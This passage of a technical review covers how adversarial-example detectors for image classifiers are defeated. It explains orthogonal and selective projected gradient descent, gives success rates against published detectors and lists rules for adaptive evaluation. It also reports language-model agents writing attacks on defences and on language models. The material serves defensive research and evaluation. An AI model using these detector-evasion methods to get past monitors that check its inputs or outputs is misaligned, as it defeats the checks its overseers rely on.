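where L is low when the classifier returns the wrong label the attacker wants, g is the detector's score, and λ sets the balance. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explained why this sum is hard to minimise and how to avoid it.

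The difficult part of ordinary PGD is getting the wrong label, since the perturbation budget is easy to enforce. A detector adds a second difficult goal, which is to avoid detection. If the attack optimizes the sum of the two objectives, it can keep improving on a goal it has already met while failing at the other. For instance, it can make an input look more and more natural to the detector while the classifier still labels it correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues call this "perturbation waste" because it uses up part of the budget without helping the attack succeed.

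A small example shows how sensitive the attack can be to the choice of λ. Suppose an input has two values, and that moving it along (2, 1) lowers L fastest, while moving it along (−3, 0) lowers g fastest. The summed objective moves the input along (2 − 3λ, 1), which lowers L only if λ is below 5/6 and lowers g only if λ is above 2/3. If the detector's gradient becomes ten times as long a few steps later, the useful range shifts to between 0.067 and 0.083, so no fixed λ works at both steps.

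Their simpler remedy, selective gradient descent, drops λ and uses each step only for a goal the attack has not yet met. A step lowers L if the classifier does not return the target label and lowers g if it does, so the attack goes back to lowering L whenever it loses the target label.

Often, though, the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, so each step undoes the one before. Orthogonal gradient descent therefore removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. When the attack is working on the classifier, it follows

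∇L − ( (∇L · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖² ) · ∇g,

which is at right angles to ∇g. When it is working on the detector, L and g swap places. In the example, removing the part of (2, 1) that lies along (−3, 0) leaves (0, 1). A small move in that direction still lowers L and leaves g unchanged. If the two gradients were exactly opposite, nothing would remain of the step, but this is unlikely for images with thousands of values.

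### Results on four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that nobody had broken before:

- The Honeypot defence plants deliberate weaknesses in a network during training, so that attacks find those first, and then flags inputs whose features match them.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to recognise adversarial examples from the classifier's hidden activations.
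- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second one whose boundary differs slightly. It assumes that adversarial examples lie near strongly curved parts of the boundary, where such a difference would change their label.
- A detector from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in images, uses statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels.

They used ImageNet for the steganalysis detector and CIFAR-10 for the others. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier returned a randomly chosen wrong class and the detector accepted the input. The table gives success rates at an L-infinity budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps. A false positive rate of 50% would make a detector useless, so the last two columns are a very strict test of the attack.

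| Detector | Designers' figure | Selective, 5% false positives | Orthogonal, 5% false positives | Selective, 50% false positives | Orthogonal, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% | not run | 54% |

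At the more usual budget of 0.031, or about 8 steps, every attack tested succeeded at least 99.6% of the time at a 5% false positive rate. The results for the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector matter most here because it relies on the boundary's shape. With a budget of 8 steps, an attacker could apparently always find an input with the chosen wrong label that was no more sensitive to the change of boundary than natural images are.

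Neither version of the attack is always better. On Dense Layer Analysis, the orthogonal version succeeded less than half as often as the selective one at the smaller budget, so an evaluator should try both. The steganalysis result is slightly less direct than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the detector's original final stage with a small neural network. It shows that the pixel statistics are easy to imitate, but the experiment did not test the exact system that was published. For the Honeypot defence and Dense Layer Analysis, the designers confirmed that the new adversarial examples evaded detection.

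### Rules for testing a defence

Bryniarski and colleagues warned against applying their attack blindly to new defences. Tramèr and colleagues had given similar advice in 2020, after breaking thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost no defence paper had included an adaptive attack in 2017, and about a third did in 2018. By 2020 nearly all did, and all thirteen defences still fell to attacks built from known techniques. The designers had the tools they needed but used them badly. Tramèr and colleagues drew these rules from the cases:

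- Keep the attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent, and add a component only after a simpler version has failed. When a simple attack fails, it is easier to find out why.
- Attack the whole defence if it has usable gradients, including any step that processes the image first, and avoid extra loss terms.
- If a defence has many parts, find the one or two that matter and aim at those.
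- Choose an objective that is easy to optimise. Aiming at each wrong class in turn, or copying the features of a natural image, can work better than just pushing the input away from its true class.
- Make sure that a higher loss always means a stronger attack. Otherwise even a perfect optimiser can return a useless answer.
- Try several optimisation methods, including some that need no gradients.
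- If the defence includes adversarial training, train it on a strong adaptive attack. Several combined defences were less robust than adversarial training alone.

They also pointed out that for any given attack, someone can design a defence that stops it without being robust. Resisting earlier attacks, even adaptive ones, is therefore only a sanity check. They asked designers to base their evaluations on attacks built for the defence being tested, and to put the results of standard attacks in an appendix.

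Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the same cases that no automatic tool could replace this work. AutoAttack's designers had tested it on four of the thirteen defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to a detector, because it searches only for misclassified inputs.

### Detectors tested against informed attackers in 2026

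The most informative recent test comes from Vashagh and Razavi-Far's *Learning to Verify* (2026). They leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, on adversarial examples that fool the classifier and also challenge the verifier. The detector rejects an input if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's predicted class.

They directly attacked this detector and four older kinds, including one based on Mahalanobis distance and one based on the classifier's confidence. The table gives detection rates for attacks that made the classifier output a chosen wrong label, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 3.0.

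| Dataset | Verifier, L-infinity, 1% false positives | Verifier, L-infinity, 5% false positives | Verifier, L2, 5% false positives | Best older detector, L-infinity, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.8% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| SVHN | 24.8% | 41.7% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 29.0% | 46.9% | 62.0% | 0.2% |

The older detectors did worse than rejecting inputs at random, which would have caught 5%. The verifier did much better under the L-infinity limit, and its detection rates for two attacks not used in training were within about a percentage point of these. Against L2 attacks it was useless on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. An L-infinity change of 8/255 on pictures of that size has an L2 norm of at most about 1.7, well below the L2 budget of 3.0, so the verifier had not been trained on such large changes. STL-10 pictures are originally larger, and if the experiment kept them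 at full size, the same budget would allow less change per pixel, which might explain the 62% on STL-10.

Almost all of the benefit came from adversarial training. In one CIFAR-10 run, leaving it out lowered the AUC from 81.7% to 1.0%. The paper's other idea was to make training attacks imitate the target class's typical activations. This slightly lowered detection and mainly improved accuracy on natural images.

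By Tramèr's formula, these CIFAR-10 figures imply a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255, which is low enough to be believable. The leading RobustBench classifier labels 75% of attacked images correctly at the same budget without rejecting any, though it is a far larger network trained on far more data. The comparison still suggests that a designer who has the resources for a robust classifier gains more from it than from this detector. The verifier's real robust accuracy may also be lower than 30%, because the tests used only targeted attacks, which are harder to carry out than attacks that accept any wrong label, and did not include the selective or orthogonal method.

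In *GraphRectify*, published a month earlier, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested a method for moving a detector from one classifier to another. Their attackers knew the detector but used a summed objective with equal, fixed weights. The average AUC was 87.7%, and 70.8% of the detector's decisions were correct at its standard threshold. The paper gives no detection rate at a low false positive rate, so these numbers are weak evidence of how the detector would perform in use.

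The results suggest that the attacks were too weak. They fooled the classifier about 91% of the time, yet longer attacks were easier to detect. The detector's AUC was 83.6% for a single step, 87.4% for 20 steps, 88.5% for 40 and 91.2% for 100. These attacks differ in more than length, but an attacker who is trying to lower the detector's score should not do worse with more steps. Perturbation waste would explain the pattern, since the loss for a wrong label can keep growing long after the label has changed.

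All the detection rates for the new detectors come from their own designers. Other researchers have had only weeks to attack them.

### Attacks written by AI agents

Weak evaluations survive partly because skilled attackers are scarce, and AI agents may end that shortage. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of 75 defences and asked for adversarial examples. Of the 75, 51 came from real research code and 24 were simple, readable versions from a self-study course. An attack succeeded if the defence's accuracy on the adversarial examples was less than half its accuracy on natural images.

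The best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences (21%). On the course versions, the best agent used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and broke 18 of 24 (75%). Messy code was a large part of the difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a software library. An attempt cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence.

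Carlini and Tramèr worked on both this benchmark and the 2020 paper that ruled out automation. The 2020 claim was about fixed tools such as AutoAttack, and it still holds for those. Agents differ from these tools because they can read a defence's code and write an attack for it, and by early 2025 they could already do part of the job. They have become much more capable since, so 21% is best read as a minimum. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised white-box attack algorithms against language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, but this does not show how well agents would do against image detectors.

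If agents keep improving at this task, designers could run a serious adaptive attack on their own detector for a few dollars before publishing it, and attackers could run one for the same price.

### What detectors can still do

Defenders can reply that many real attackers know nothing about the detector. Recent detectors are very effective against standard attacks. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) protected CLIP with a detector that uses the model's internal features. It caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks and wrongly flagged only 27 of 100,000 natural images. Although it was trained only on PGD examples, its detection rate never fell below 99.4% across five standard attacks. It added less than 3 milliseconds per image.

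In that study, every attack targeted CLIP alone. The detector's scores are smooth functions of CLIP's features, so an informed attacker would have useful gradients to follow, and there is no good reason to expect the 99.97% figure to hold. Ben Hmida and colleagues (2026) also report near-perfect detection of standard attacks in *NeuroTrace*, using a record of which parts of the network an input activates. They say they did not test attackers who target the detector. Some of their CIFAR-10 attacks could change each pixel value by up to 77 brightness steps, which makes detection easier. Recording one input took them between 4 and 25 seconds.

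Keeping a detector secret protects it less than these figures suggest. The high-confidence examples that defeated the LID detector were made without taking it into account, and Carlini and Wagner evaded the density detector using a copy estimated from other data. An attacker who only pushes inputs deeper into the wrong class as a precaution may get past a detector without knowing it exists.

A detector can also make attacks harder. Evading the dropout detector took a perturbation about five times as large as fooling an unprotected CIFAR-10 network, though one still too small to see. When perturbations were limited to 0.01, a small size, Dense Layer Analysis stopped 17% of even the best attacks by Bryniarski and colleagues. The extra computation is not a great obstacle, since their attacks took a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet with a single graphics card. The added difficulty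 therefore helps mainly against attackers who can make only very small perturbations, or who have no copy of the detector and can submit only a few inputs.

Combining detection with robust training is the most promising approach. The verifier's results depended on adversarial training, and the layer-based detector of Yun and colleagues was also much harder to evade on an adversarially trained classifier. Both results come from the defences' own designers, who tested a small set of attacks. The certified figures in Tramèr's audit are more reliable. At a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified classifier kept 33% accuracy and the certified detector 37%. The two systems differ in other ways, so the option to reject inputs may account for only part of the 4-point difference.
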